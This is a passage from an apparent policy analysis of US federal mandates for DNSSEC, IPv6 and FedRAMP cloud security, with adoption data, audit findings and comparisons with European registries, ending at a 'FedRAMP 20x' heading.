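The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, tested 297 popular federal sites for DNSSEC in November 2016 and found no errors on 90 percent of them. ITIF's *A Closer Look at DNSSEC on U.S. Government Websites* (2017) describes a March 2017 retest of the 30 failures, in which four passed and 21 still had no DNSSEC. At least eight of the 21, including house.gov and supremecourt.gov, belonged to Congress or the courts, which M-08-23 did not bind. Compliance among executive agencies was therefore somewhat higher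 than 90 percent, though it took about seven years longer than OMB had allowed.

In one month in the spring of 2011, NIST's daily scans of federal domains found 72 errors that would have made a validating resolver reject the domain, and some lasted 27 days. Rose thought they lasted so long because hardly any outside resolvers were checking, so nobody complained. The scans caught errors that users would normally have reported, and a year into the monitoring the monthly count was 15.

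In January 2012, NASA made a mistake while replacing a key for nasa.gov, and Comcast's customers could no longer reach the site. Comcast was then the only major American internet provider that validated for all its customers. Rose reports that users in such cases complain first on social media and then to their provider's help desk. Other providers deciding whether to validate could see that Comcast had taken the blame for NASA's error, and that customers of providers that did not validate had noticed nothing. In this case, the government's example probably discouraged companies from validating.

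Federal agencies still make mistakes with DNSSEC. IANIX's *time.nist.gov DNSSEC Outage* (2025), part of a website that logs DNSSEC failures, records that NIST's internet time service failed validation for more than a day in July 2025. NIST also publishes the federal guide to running DNSSEC, the *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide* by Rose, Liu and Gibson (2026).

### What followed outside government

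The DNS root and most top-level domains are now signed. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's names, and Verisign signed the root in July 2010. Verisign signed .net that December and .com the following March. By 2023, 1,354 of the 1,464 top-level domains had a fingerprint of their signing key in the root, according to APNIC's *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023). ICANN requires every new generic top-level domain to be signed.

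The federal order may have caused this, but it came out in the same month as Kaminsky's presentation, so the timing does not show which of the two was responsible. Huston and Michaelson (2012), in *Counting DNSSEC*, credited the publication of the attack. Oberman's message of August 2008 already listed .org, which no federal order covered, among the domains due to be signed "very soon". The government's influence was most direct at the root, where the Commerce Department then had to approve changes. The department had that power as an overseer, and would have had it even if no agency had signed its domains.

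DNSSEC software also improved, partly because of federal agencies. They bought appliances that automate signing, and Rose traced one class of error in the federal scans to a fault in an appliance. Its maker patched the fault, which also benefited its other customers. But federal demand did not bring DNSSEC into all the products that agencies bought. In 2014, five years after the deadline, some agencies moving to cloud services were failing their compliance checks because the cloud provider did not support DNSSEC.

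Most owners of private domains did not sign them. In 2023, about 7 million .com domains, or 4.3 percent, had DNSSEC. At the start of 2020, nine years after Verisign made signing possible in .com, about 1.5 million did, or roughly 1 percent. M-08-23 is unlikely to have caused the growth since then, which began more than ten years after the memorandum. *State of DNSSEC*, a count by the security vendor Whisper Security, puts the share at 4.7 percent across 209 million names in .com and other generic domains.

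People in the industry often quote a much higher figure for DNSSEC adoption. APNIC's *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026) gives worldwide rates for 2025 of 36 percent for validation, the share of users whose resolvers check signatures, and 7 percent for secure delegation, the share of domains with a fingerprint in the parent domain that lets resolvers check them. Most users with validating resolvers are therefore protected on only a small part of the sites they visit.

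Validation spread further than signing because far fewer people had to decide on it. An internet provider can switch on validation for millions of customers without any action on their part, while signing needs action on each of several hundred million domains. Google and Cloudflare, which run free public resolvers, accounted for about half of the validation that APNIC measured in 2023. Huston reports in *Some DNSSEC Measurements* that some providers, including networks in Romania and Portugal, have turned validation off again.

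Even 7 percent overstates how much DNSSEC protects in practice, because the busiest domains are mostly unsigned. APNIC estimated in 2023 that about 3 percent of queries were for signed names and 30 percent of users had validating resolvers, so about 1 percent of queries were validated. The share of queries for signed names had risen to 10 percent by September 2026, according to TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), which republishes Cloudflare's data. In the same data, only 0.54 percent of queries were validated end to end, partly because few of the devices and smaller resolvers that send queries to Cloudflare ask for signatures.

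### Why owners do not sign

Geoff Huston, chief scientist of APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, gave an economic explanation in APNIC's *Calling time on DNSSEC?* (2024). When a browser opens a site over HTTPS, it takes a moment to check the certificate, and its own user benefits by getting an encrypted connection to a server that has proved its identity. DNSSEC requires work from many parties that get little in return. The domain's owner and every domain above it have to sign, the servers have to store and send larger answers, and the resolver has to fetch and check them.

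A browser does not normally detect whether the resolver checked the DNSSEC signatures, so it has to check the site's certificate anyway. That check makes a forged address matter much less, because an impostor's server cannot normally present a valid certificate for the name. An owner who signs a domain therefore takes on extra work and the risk of an outage like NASA's to protect visitors who already get most of that protection from HTTPS. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple have the engineers to run DNSSEC but leave their most heavily used domains unsigned.

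HTTPS makes DNSSEC less valuable but does not replace it, because the DNS also directs other traffic, such as email. In 2012 the IETF published DANE, a way to make HTTPS itself depend on DNSSEC. A site's owner publishes its HTTPS key in its signed DNS records, so browsers would not need certificate authorities to vouch for it. Huston thinks DANE might have succeeded if somebody had proposed it in the mid-1990s. By the time engineers had refined the idea, certificate authorities were so well established that the cost of switching looked too high.

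Edward Lewis, a member of the team that first designed DNSSEC, replied two months later in *Where Did DNSSEC Go Wrong?* (2024). He agrees that the economics discourage adoption but thinks the design does too. Servers in the 1990s were so insecure that the designers wanted private keys kept on machines with no network connection, so owners had to sign every possible answer in advance. That is easy for names that exist, but nobody can list all the names that do not. The designers' solution was to sort the existing names and sign a statement about each gap between them, which made answers larger and revealed more about the domain than the question required.

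The designers also treated each domain as self-contained and tried to minimize contact with the parent domain. Lewis traces two problems to this, the extra key that most domains use and the weak link between parent and child. The designers expected adoption to spread upwards from individual domains, with the root perhaps last. Instead it spread from the top down, and by some estimates more than 90 percent of the root and other infrastructure domains are signed, compared with fewer than 10 percent of those further down. Engineers who tested the design at early workshops could write their own tools, so they underestimated how hard it would be for everyone else. Lewis wants engineers to treat low adoption as criticism of the protocol rather than as a reason for more promotion.

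The two explanations are compatible, because the design sets the cost and HTTPS limits the benefit, but they differ on how much a simpler DNSSEC could achieve. Huston argues that nobody can fix the incentive problem while HTTPS does so much of the same job at a cost its users can see. Big technology companies are evidence for this view, because complexity alone would not stop them from signing their domains. A small survey of 905 domains in CircleID's *DNSSEC Doesn't Need a Better Story* (2026) also suggests that technical skill does not decide who signs. Large cloud companies had signed 20 percent of their domains, DNS and hosting specialists 29 percent, and governments outside the American mandate 34 percent. But signing rates are much higher in some national domains where somebody has reduced the cost for ordinary owners, which supports Lewis.

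### Changing a key

Much of that cost comes from replacing keys. Most signed domains have two keys. The zone signing key signs the records, and the owner can replace it without involving anyone else. The key signing key signs only the list of the domain's public keys, but the parent domain publishes that key's fingerprint, so the owner cannot replace it alone.

Suppose the owner of example.com wants to replace its key signing key. In one common method, the owner creates a new key, publishes it beside the old one and signs the list of keys with both. The owner waits until every resolver has discarded its cached copy of the old list, then sends the new key's fingerprint to the registrar, the company that sold the domain. The registrar passes it to the registry, which runs .com, and the registry publishes it in place of the old fingerprint. Some resolvers will still have the old fingerprint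 cached, so the owner has to wait again before removing the old key.

If the owner removes the old key too soon, or the registrar never passes on the new fingerprint, resolvers have a fingerprint that matches none of the domain's keys. They can't distinguish this from an attack, so they reject every answer from the domain. Rose found that botched key changes and expired signatures caused most of the errors in federal domains, and that errors increased during holiday periods, when administrators were away. Renewing an HTTPS certificate is simpler because the owner doesn't have to coordinate the change with a parent domain.

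The registrar can also stop an owner from using DNSSEC at all, because the owner needs the registrar to deliver the first fingerprint. Bayer, Nosyk and colleagues (2022), in *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*, a report for the European Commission, scanned 251 million domains in 2021 and got usable replies from 227 million. They found at least one DNSSEC record on 15.2 million, but 5.7 million of these had keys or signatures and no fingerprint in the parent, so more than a third of the domains where somebody had begun to set up DNSSEC got no protection from it.

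Some registrars have made DNSSEC easy to adopt. The French registrar and web host OVH offered it with one click at no charge, and GoDaddy sold a similar service. Danish law required the .dk registry to ensure that by January 2021 every registrar selling .dk names supported DNSSEC and offered signing to its customers.

### Discounts in the Netherlands, Sweden and the Czech Republic

Bayer and colleagues found correct signatures on 59 percent of the Czech domains (.cz) in their scan, 55 percent of the Swedish ones (.se) and 51 percent of the Dutch ones (.nl). The share was 1.8 percent for Germany, 2.6 percent for Britain and 2.4 percent for .com. By early 2023 the Dutch registry, SIDN, was reporting about 60 percent for .nl.

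SIDN charges registrars a lower fee for a signed domain than for an unsigned one. The saving on a single name is too small to interest its owner, but it adds up for a registrar with 100,000 names. Many registrars also run the DNS servers for the names they sell, so they can sign all of them with the same software and submit the key fingerprints themselves. The discount works because it goes to companies that can sign domains on their customers' behalf, much as hosting companies could turn on HTTPS for every site they hosted.

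The Swedish registry also used price incentives and gave guidance on deploying DNSSEC. The Czech registry gave financial incentives and technical help to both registrars and internet providers, which encouraged both signing and validation.

The Czech government included DNSSEC in its "Digital Czech Republic" programme. Since 2012, DNSSEC has been on the Dutch government's list of open standards, which public bodies must ask for when they buy information technology above a certain value, or explain why they did not. A company that wants to host a Dutch city's website therefore has a commercial reason to support DNSSEC, and can then offer it to private customers too. M-08-23 required American agencies to sign their own domains, so any pressure on their suppliers was indirect.

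Bayer and colleagues concluded that price incentives were the main reason for the high DNSSEC adoption rates, since the Czech, Swedish, Dutch and Norwegian registries had all used them. This is a correlation, and they did not compare these registries with similar ones that offered no discount. The Dutch and Czech discounts also coincided with government support, and they did not separate the two effects.

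A few months after Denmark's deadline for registrars to offer DNSSEC, Bayer and colleagues found correct signatures on 30 percent of .dk domains, far above .com and well below .nl. Such a rule may therefore achieve a good deal, though it had only just come into force and some of those names were probably signed earlier. In the United States, agencies had signed 82 percent of their domains by 2014, but .com had no discount and its signing rate was still around 1 percent in 2020. Money paid to registrars was probably the main reason signing spread in the three European countries. The Dutch purchasing rule may have helped by making sure that suppliers could sign, but there is little evidence that government example alone led private owners to do so.

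### Automation and certificate authorities

In the past few years engineers have tried to take the manual steps out of DNSSEC. The company that runs a domain's DNS servers can publish a new key's fingerprint among the domain's records and sign it with the current key. The registry or registrar finds the fingerprint, checks the signature against the key it already trusts and updates the parent zone. The Swiss, Czech and Swedish registries, among others, already do this, but they differ in the details, which confuses owners with names in several countries.

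In July 2026 the IETF published common recommendations for these updates as RFC 10026, *Operational Recommendations for DNSSEC Delegation Signer (DS) Automation*, by Sheng and Thomassen. It tells registries and registrars to cancel an update unless all of the domain's servers give the same request and the domain would still validate after the change. Resolvers should cache a new fingerprint for only 5 to 15 minutes at first, so that the owner can quickly undo a mistake. Registrars often lock a domain to prevent accidental or hostile changes, and RFC 10026 says that such a lock alone must not stop automatic updates. Without that rule, locked domains would still need a person to change their keys.

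These recommendations do not yet help owners of .com names, which number 159.4 million and make up 42 percent of all domains. Registries for generic domains need ICANN's approval before they can automate, and ICANN was still considering it as of August 2026. The 2026 APNIC article compares automation to Let's Encrypt, whose free, automatic certificates removed most of the work of HTTPS. But browser makers also gave site owners a reason to adopt HTTPS by warning visitors about unencrypted pages, and no major browser warns visitors about unsigned domains.

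Certificate authorities have recently given domain owners a different reason to sign. Before issuing a certificate, an authority often checks the DNS for a particular record that shows the applicant controls the domain. It also checks for a record in which the owner can name the authorities allowed to issue certificates for the domain. An attacker who forges the answers to these lookups could obtain a genuine certificate for someone else's site, and the browser's check would not detect the impostor. This is the main weakness in the argument that HTTPS makes DNSSEC unnecessary.

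The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for certificates, voted in June 2025 to close the gap for signed domains. Its *Ballot SC-085v2* (2025) has required authorities since 15 March 2026 to check any DNSSEC signatures on both kinds of lookup. *Ballot SMC014* (2025) set the same date for email certificates. Authorities make these lookups from several places on the internet to guard against local tampering, and *Ballot SC100* (2026) clarified in August 2026 that they have to check signatures only from their main location.

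The 2025 rule benefits owners of signed domains regardless of which resolvers their customers use. However, an owner whose signatures fail may be unable to renew a certificate until they are fixed. Apple proposed the rule, with support from Google's Chrome team among others, and no member voted against it. The Forum expected little effect on most lookups, since few of the domains that appear in certificates use DNSSEC. Certificate authorities still issue certificates for unsigned domains, so owners who do nothing face no penalty.

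## IPv6 in federal networks

Every machine on the internet needs a numerical address so that others can send it data. IPv4, the version of the Internet Protocol in use since 1983, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, fewer than the number of people alive. Its replacement, IPv6, dates from 1998 and uses 128-bit addresses instead of 32-bit ones, which allows about 340 trillion trillion trillion addresses.

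The global pool of unallocated IPv4 addresses ran out in 2011 and the North American pool in 2015, according to *If Not Now, When?*, an opinion article on the homeland security news site HSToday. The internet kept growing because networks share addresses through network address translation. A home router gives each device a private address that works only inside the house. When a laptop contacts a website, the router substitutes its own public address, notes which device started the connection, and passes the reply back to that device. Internet providers and mobile carriers do the same with much larger machines, putting many customers behind each public address.

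A carrier that shares IPv4 addresses among customers has to buy and run the machines that do it. Outside computers cannot easily start a connection to a customer's device, and a website that blocks one abusive user's address may block hundreds of other customers too. But most people never notice these problems, so for them IPv4 still works.

### Why an early adopter gains little

IPv6 machines cannot communicate directly with IPv4 machines, so a company that switched entirely to IPv6 would lose contact with every IPv4-only network. Most adopters therefore run both systems side by side (dual-stack), and must manage addresses, write firewall rules and troubleshoot faults for both. Companies that stay on IPv4 lose nothing, because they can still reach every dual-stack adopter.

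A network can instead run only IPv6 and translate at its border. *US Government & FNAL IPv6 Update* (DeMar and Buraglio, 2022) describes how Fermilab, an Energy Department physics laboratory, uses this method. When an IPv6-only computer looks up a website that has only an IPv4 address, the translation service creates an IPv6 address that contains the IPv4 one. The computer sends its data to that address, and a gateway extracts the IPv4 address and forwards the data. This simplifies the network inside the border, but the gateway still needs IPv4 addresses, and programs with IPv4 addresses written into their code can fail.

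An organization that adopts IPv6 pays for it immediately, but the main saving comes from dropping IPv4, which depends on everyone else adopting IPv6 too. The value of a DNSSEC signature similarly depends on other people's resolvers. A carrier that is short of IPv4 addresses saves money from the start, because each connection its customers make over IPv6 bypasses the machines that let them share IPv4 addresses. The Defense Department and other early users of the internet had no such reason to hurry, because they had obtained large blocks of IPv4 addresses while these were plentiful.

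### A disputed security benefit

IPv6 is a networking standard, and using it does not in itself encrypt a connection or prove who is at the other end. Federal officials have still promoted it partly for security. The HSToday article, by a former technology co-chair of the Federal IPv6 Task Force, argues that attackers can get in separately through IPv4 and IPv6, so a dual-stack network, which runs both, has twice as much to defend as an IPv6-only network. Russell Vought, then OMB's director, argued in *Completing the Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)* (2020) that IPv6 has enough addresses for an organisation to arrange them to match its security design, which simplifies its security settings. The number of addresses also makes it much harder to find targets by trying every one.

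Most of these benefits arrive only once IPv4 is removed. Until then, IPv6 adds a second system that administrators can misconfigure, so an agency that stops halfway may be less secure than one that never began. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration warned of this risk in dual-stack networks in its 2024 audit of the Internal Revenue Service, *The IRS Is Not Meeting Key Federal Requirements in Its Transition*. Security staff at the Defense Department had worried that they were not ready to support IPv6, and Federal News Network reported in 2021 that the department was using a trial to show that its tools could track IPv6 traffic. As MeriTalk describes its guidance, the National Security Agency considers IPv6 a change with broad effects on security that organisations should handle with care.

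Advocates sometimes overstate the security benefit of IPv6. HSToday's "doubled attack surface" refers to the number of protocols, and the article gives no estimate of how many intrusions a single protocol would have prevented. TIGTA listed denial-of-service floods and forged addresses among the attacks that IPv6-only networks would avoid, but attackers can do both over IPv6. The argument for running IPv6 alone is reasonable, though nobody has quantified the gain. The argument that adding IPv6 to an IPv4 network makes it safer is much weaker, and most organisations have done only that.

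### The 2005 order and the meaning of "backbone"

The Defense Department began its move to IPv6 with a 2003 memorandum, according to HPCMP's *Federal Government Organizations other than the Department of War*, a page from the department's supercomputing programme. In August 2005, Karen Evans, who later signed the DNSSEC memorandum, told civilian agencies to have IPv6 running on their backbone networks by 30 June 2008.

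The order did not define "backbone network", and a federal working group settled on a very narrow meaning. James Lindley, an engineer at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), described it on a network operators' mailing list in *hat tip to .gov hostmasters* (2008). The backbone was the wire between an agency's outermost router and the next router in line, plus any device on that wire, such as a firewall. Nothing further inside the agency needed IPv6. Lindley added that three months after the deadline, NIST was still working out what "IPv6 compatible" meant. He joked that the order was "airline magazine engineering", in which an executive sets a date for a technology that neither side understands well, provides no money and leaves a crucial term undefined.

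Kevin Oberman, the engineer who had predicted that the DNSSEC order would put pressure on Verisign, wrote in the same exchange that agencies had met the goal with very little effort. They had to show that their backbones could carry IPv6, but nobody had to use it. The Energy Department's research network, where Oberman worked, had offered IPv6 as a regular service since 2002, so it needed no changes to meet the goal.

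Agencies therefore complied in a way that could hardly affect anyone outside government. They did not need to put IPv6 on their websites, retrain staff beyond a few network engineers or ask business partners to change. On the day of the deadline, InternetNews' *IPv6 mandate hits U.S. government today* (2008) reported that IPv6 was "still not a reality" for mainstream American companies.

### Public services, from 2010

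Vivek Kundra, the federal chief information officer, issued the next order on 28 September 2010, and it was harder to satisfy on paper alone. *White House Sets IPv6 Adoption Timeline for Federal Agencies* (Prince, 2010) reported its two deadlines. By the end of fiscal 2012 (30 September 2012), agencies had to run their public websites, email and DNS servers over IPv6 as well as IPv4. By the end of fiscal 2014, they had to do the same for internal programs that communicate with the public internet and for the networks that support them.

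Outsiders could check whether agencies met the first of these deadlines. A monitor built by NIST, described in *Estimating IPv6 & DNSSEC External Service Deployment Status*, looks up the DNS, mail and web servers of each federal domain, records whether they have IPv6 addresses and tries to use each service over IPv6. The test is lenient, since a service passes if even one of its IPv6 addresses fully works.

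Agencies still did badly at deploying IPv6. Computerwoche's *The sorry state of federal IPv6 support* reported a weekly count in which only 10 of 1,565 federal domains passed on all three services (DNS, email and websites). In February 2012, seven months before the deadline, the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, had IPv6 working on 29 of 302 services. These were 26 DNS services and three websites, with no email. The department already had working DNSSEC on 108 of its 131 domains. After the deadline, Nephos6 (2013) gave NIST's government-wide figures for IPv6 as 25.5 percent for DNS, 15.6 percent for email and 28.7 percent for websites.

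By the end of January 2020, NIST estimated that agencies had IPv6 on 80 to 85 percent of DNS services and 45 to 50 percent of email, but only around 25 percent of the web, according to Nextgov's *OMB to Agencies*. If the web figure is right, federal websites had made no progress in seven years. Another NIST count in the same article is much higher, with 1,412 of 1,826 public services (77 percent) at the largest agencies having moved completely to IPv6 by March 2020. The two counts probably cover different sets of domains, so the true figure for federal websites is uncertain.

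By then, website owners could adopt IPv6 with little work. In a study published by CircleID (2018), David Belson of Oracle Dyn noted that many cloud companies and content delivery networks (which keep copies of a site on servers near its visitors) had turned IPv6 on by default or made it a simple option. *The State of IPv6 Across US Government*, by IPinfo, a company that sells data about internet addresses, suggests that those defaults explain most of government's IPv6 adoption. IPinfo found IPv6 on 2,725 of 13,338 .gov domains at all levels of government, or 20.4 percent. Cloudflare served 70.8 percent of the domains with IPv6, and agencies' own networks served 2.4 percent. The adoption rate was 27.1 percent in the category that includes federal agencies and 4.4 percent on military (.mil) domains, although the Defense Department had started first.

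NIST's monitor still shows gaps in federal IPv6 support. On 14 May 2026, it recorded IPv6 working on the website and all five DNS servers of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's main domain, but on none of its four mail servers. This is one agency, but the deadline for all three services had passed more than 13 years earlier.

### IPv6-only, from 2020

Vought's memorandum, M-21-07 of 19 November 2020, abandoned the dual-stack approach as too complex to maintain. It told agencies to write plans for at least 20 percent of the IP-enabled devices and systems on federal networks to operate in IPv6-only environments by the end of fiscal 2023, 50 percent by the end of fiscal 2024 and 80 percent by the end of fiscal 2025 (30 September 2025). Agencies also had to justify any system they could not convert and schedule its replacement or retirement. Public websites could keep an IPv4 connection at their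 outer edge, and national security systems were exempt.

OMB weakened the text slightly between the March 2020 draft and the final memorandum. In the draft, Vought defined IPv6-only as an environment from which IPv4 had been completely removed. The final memorandum defines it as a state in which a system's IPv4 functions are not in use. The draft also told agencies to publish a plan for phasing out IPv4, while the final version asked them only to include a statement of "strategic intent" in their published policies.

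Agencies were far short of these targets. DeMar and Buraglio cited agencies' own security reports from October 2022, in which the Energy Department ranked first, with about 1.2 percent of its assets running only IPv6. The next department had less than 0.01 percent. DeMar and Buraglio wrote that agencies had done less to meet OMB's IPv6 goals as those goals became harder.

The most detailed evidence comes from the IRS, which had IPv6 on a network covering more than 500 sites by 2016 and ran both IPv4 and IPv6 on its employees' computers by 2021. At the end of fiscal 2023, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found that 28 of the agency's more than 200,000 devices and systems were IPv6-only, against a target of 20 percent. The IRS had taken 18 of those offline because of communication problems, and the other 10 were in development or test environments. It had also missed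 the 2021 deadline for trying out one IPv6-only system, and ran the trial in late 2023 after the auditors asked for proof.

The IRS rejected TIGTA's recommendation to reach 50 percent in 2024. It said it had a schedule for updating its older systems by September 2026 and was waiting for guidance from the Treasury, but it gave the auditors no evidence of the schedule or of any Treasury guidance extending OMB's deadlines. It also refused to make its public-facing servers IPv6-only, because that could cut off taxpayers who had only IPv4. OMB had made an exception for the same difficulty in its HTTPS order. The difficulty only partly excuses the IRS, since the memorandum let agencies keep IPv4 at the edge and a translation gateway like Fermilab's could have connected IPv6-only office computers to older systems. But an agency that collected about $4.7 trillion in fiscal 2023 would have risked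 a great deal by experimenting with its network, and taxpayers would have seen little benefit.

The main account of the 2025 deadline is an HSToday article by someone who helped shape the policy, still thinks the timetable was realistic, and blames agencies for lacking the will to carry it out. The article's evidence that agencies missed the target is that none had announced reaching 80 percent by October 2025. That is weak evidence on its own, but the IRS and Energy Department figures make the conclusion very likely correct. The Defense Department issued another phased plan only in December 2024, as MeriTalk reported, and the IRS's own schedule ran a year past the deadline.

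OMB should be able to tell how far agencies have moved to IPv6, because they report how many devices run only IPv4, only IPv6 or both when they answer CISA's security questionnaire, *FY 2025 CIO FISMA Metrics* (2024). No government-wide total for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. Such totals might also be unreliable, since the IRS reported 186,675 devices and systems to convert in March 2024, while TIGTA counted 165,251.

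### What the purchasing rule achieved

The government has asked its suppliers for IPv6 since the 2005 order, and a December 2009 amendment to the Federal Acquisition Regulation made this a formal rule. When an agency buys technology that uses the Internet Protocol, its requirements must refer to the USGv6 Profile, NIST's list of the IPv6 capabilities that each type of product should have. The supplier must show that its product meets those requirements through the USGv6 Test Program, where accredited outside laboratories test commercial products. An agency's chief information officer can waive the requirement. OMB expected agencies to become able to use IPv6 gradually, as they replaced old equipment.

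Vought called the federal effort as a whole "a vital catalyst" for commercial IPv6 technology but offered no data. The rule cannot have introduced IPv6 into network equipment, because the Energy Department's research network was using it in 2002 and agencies found their backbones easy to prepare by 2008. But it may well have sped up and improved later IPv6 support, because makers of routers and operating systems sell largely the same products to agencies and companies, and common tests help equipment from different makers work together. No study seems to have compared suppliers that sold to agencies with those that did not, so the size of this effect is unknown.

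Support was also shallower than the rule implied. HSToday reported that agencies found some products described as ready for IPv6 could pass its traffic but lacked management functions, kept different logs or ran with fewer features. It is unclear from the article which of these products had been through NIST's tests, but the tests would not necessarily have caught such faults, because they cover whether a product follows the specification and works with other products. OMB left agencies to test performance, security and fit with their other systems. A firewall could therefore pass NIST's tests while its reporting screens still showed only IPv4.

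Suppliers had little reason to complete their IPv6 support, because few customers ran IPv6 without IPv4 and discovered what was missing. HSToday calls this a market failure, in which weak demand for complete products gives suppliers too little incentive to build them. Government was supposed to create that demand, but the purchasing rule did not require agencies to turn IPv6 on. NIST says the USGv6 programme is about acquisition and makes no recommendations on deployment.

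Agencies did not always apply the rule either. TIGTA examined 12 IRS technology purchases from fiscal 2021 to 2023, including printers, network switches and surveillance cameras, and found missing or inaccurate IPv6 paperwork for eight. In one case the IRS had wrongly recorded that the product did not need the Internet Protocol. The auditors chose these 12 by hand from 7,299, so the failure rate may not hold for the rest. All five waivers they checked had expired before the IRS renewed them. If other agencies were as lax, suppliers could expect to win federal business without complete IPv6 support.

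### Who turned IPv6 on

In 2020 ARIN, the registry that allocates IP addresses in North America, welcomed OMB's draft memorandum in *U.S. Federal Government Plans for IPv6-Only Readiness*. ARIN praised the government's leadership in planning for IPv6-only networks, but said mobile carriers were driving adoption in the region because they had no other way to connect large numbers of new customers.

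A carrier saves money on address sharing only if the sites its customers visit also support IPv6. Google, Facebook and several other large companies permanently turned on IPv6 in June 2012 at World IPv6 Launch, an industry event. Because a few companies account for much of what people do online, IPv6 became useful to carriers before most websites supported it. Customers did not have to do anything, since phones and browsers automatically use IPv6 when it is available.

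Outside federal networks, a single company's decision could change measured IPv6 adoption. A census in CircleID (2011) found that the share of domains with IPv6 on their DNS servers had risen from 1.27 percent to 25.4 percent in a year, mostly because the registrar Go Daddy had added it. Without Go Daddy, the share was just over 3 percent. Fewer than 1 percent of the domains surveyed had IPv6 on their web servers, so the increase made almost no websites reachable over IPv6.

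Nextgov reported that by the end of February 2020, almost 31 percent of Google's users worldwide and 37 percent of those in the United States reached it over IPv6. Vought said commercial use had surged in the five years before the 2020 memorandum. That surge came at least seven years after agencies had met the first federal deadline, and during a period when, by one NIST count, IPv6 adoption on federal websites had stalled. The memorandum urged agencies to "keep pace with" industry.

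A country where most people can use IPv6 may still send much of its traffic over IPv4. *Towards a Non-Binary View of IPv6 Adoption* (2025) examined users' traffic and found that the IPv6 share varied greatly between people and from day to day, with a standard deviation of more than 15 percent.

### Leading countries

According to APNIC measurements reported by HSToday, IPv6 adoption in the United States was around 50 percent in October 2025, which ranked it 16th in the world. Adoption was above 77 percent in India, with more than 600 million users, and above 75 percent in France and Germany. Vietnam was also ahead of the United States. Belgium was the first country to pass 50 percent, in 2016.

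Governments in several of these countries also promoted IPv6, but they focused on carriers. India's telecommunications department published roadmaps in 2010 and 2013 that set dates for both carriers and public bodies. Use grew quickly after 2016, when Reliance Jio opened a new mobile network that gave its customers IPv6 and signed up more than 100 million people within months. A new carrier of that size could not have found enough IPv4 addresses to give each customer one, so it would probably have needed IPv6 even without the roadmaps. France's regulator made IPv6 support a condition of its main 5G licences, though French use was already growing.

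Belgium had no general order to adopt IPv6. In 2012 its internet providers agreed with the authorities to put no more than 16 customers behind one IPv4 address, so that police could trace suspects. The limit made address sharing more expensive and IPv6 more attractive, and Belgium led the world in IPv6 adoption from 2014 to 2018. The timing is consistent with the limit having helped, but its effect is hard to separate from that of a market dominated by a few companies.

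The American orders applied only to agencies and did not change carriers' costs. That could explain why 20 years of federal mandates did not put the United States ahead, but so could the country's early start on the internet. American companies and universities obtained far more IPv4 addresses than their counterparts in India, and an organisation with spare addresses has less reason to move to IPv6. The ranking is therefore poor evidence that the federal orders had no effect. It does count against the idea that a government can lead a country to IPv6 mainly by adopting it first, since India, with far fewer IPv4 addresses, went from almost no use to the top of the ranking in under ten years.

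## FedRAMP and the security of commercial cloud services

Agencies could satisfy the IPv6 purchasing rule by buying equipment with a feature they never switched on. FedRAMP makes this harder because it applies to the services agencies use every day. A cloud provider that wants federal customers has to let an outside firm test its security, fix the problems the firm finds and keep reporting to the agencies that buy from it. A provider that refuses should lose the sale, so the government has more leverage over industry here than it had with HTTPS, DNSSEC or IPv6.

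### What a provider has to do

A cloud service is computing that a customer rents over a network. It may be bare servers, a platform for building programs or a finished application such as email. FedRAMP covers services that hold or process federal information on an agency's behalf. OMB's 2024 memorandum exempts search engines, social media and systems that serve only one agency, among others.

*Cloud Security* (2024), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the traditional FedRAMP process. The provider first assigns its service one of NIST's three impact levels, based on the damage a breach would do. Police and health systems are typically high impact. In April 2023, about 76 percent of agencies' authorizations were for moderate-impact services and 17 percent were for high-impact ones.

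The impact level determines which controls the provider must meet. FedRAMP takes them from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards whose fifth revision gives the traditional process its name, Rev5. The moderate list has 323 controls and the high list 410. Some are technical, such as encrypting data with a module that has passed federal tests. Others concern the organisation, such as training staff or rehearsing the response to a break-in. The provider writes a system security plan that explains how it meets each control.

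The cloud provider then hires a third-party assessment organisation, a private firm that FedRAMP has accredited, to test the controls. The firm writes a report, and the provider draws up a schedule for fixing the remaining weaknesses. An agency that wants the service, known as the sponsor, reads these documents and decides whether to accept the risk. If it does, it signs an authority to operate. FedRAMP's office in GSA reviews the package and adds the service to a public marketplace.

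A second agency can then use the same assessment. Under a 2022 statute, it must presume that the assessment is adequate at the same or a lower impact level, unless it can show that it needs more or that the package is seriously deficient. Each agency still signs its own authorization and decides for itself whether to accept the risk.

The next step is continuous monitoring, in which the provider regularly sends its customers evidence such as vulnerability scan results. Agencies often neglect this step. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026) examined two cloud systems at each of four agencies and found that the agencies had fully carried out continuous monitoring for three of the eight. Most had a plan but did not always review what the provider sent. Providers have also missed messages from FedRAMP, which wrote new rules in late 2025 after its messages about an emergency CISA directive failed to reach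 them. FedRAMP (2026) attributed the failure to providers' poorly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems.

### The first 13 years

The federal chief information officer created FedRAMP with a memorandum of 8 December 2011, when the White House was pressing agencies to move to the cloud. Until then, each agency had vetted cloud services for itself, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently. Under FedRAMP, a provider could find an agency sponsor or apply to a joint board of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration.

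GAO counted 390 authorizations at the 24 major agencies in June 2017, 926 in July 2019 and 1,478 in April 2023. The marketplace listed 300 authorized services by then, or about one for every five authorizations, so agencies were reusing one another's work. They did so unevenly, with six agencies holding 100 or more authorizations and 13 holding fewer than 50. Nine agencies also told OMB that in early fiscal 2023 they were using cloud services that FedRAMP had not authorized. GAO blamed this partly on OMB, which had not adequately monitored whether agencies followed its rule requiring FedRAMP authorization.

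Congress wrote the programme into law in December 2022. In July 2024 OMB replaced the 2011 memorandum with M-24-15, which called for a marketplace of many thousands of services and a much more automated process. The new memorandum also let FedRAMP's director authorize a service that had no sponsor, if several agencies could be expected to use it. A year-end review by FedRAMP (2025) describes "a program operating in crisis" at the start of fiscal 2025, with waits of more than a year and sometimes nearly two, about 90 services in the backlog, and little more than 350 services through the process in 13 years. The joint board had closed before a replacement was ready, which stranded providers who had spent money on its route.

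### FedRAMP 20x

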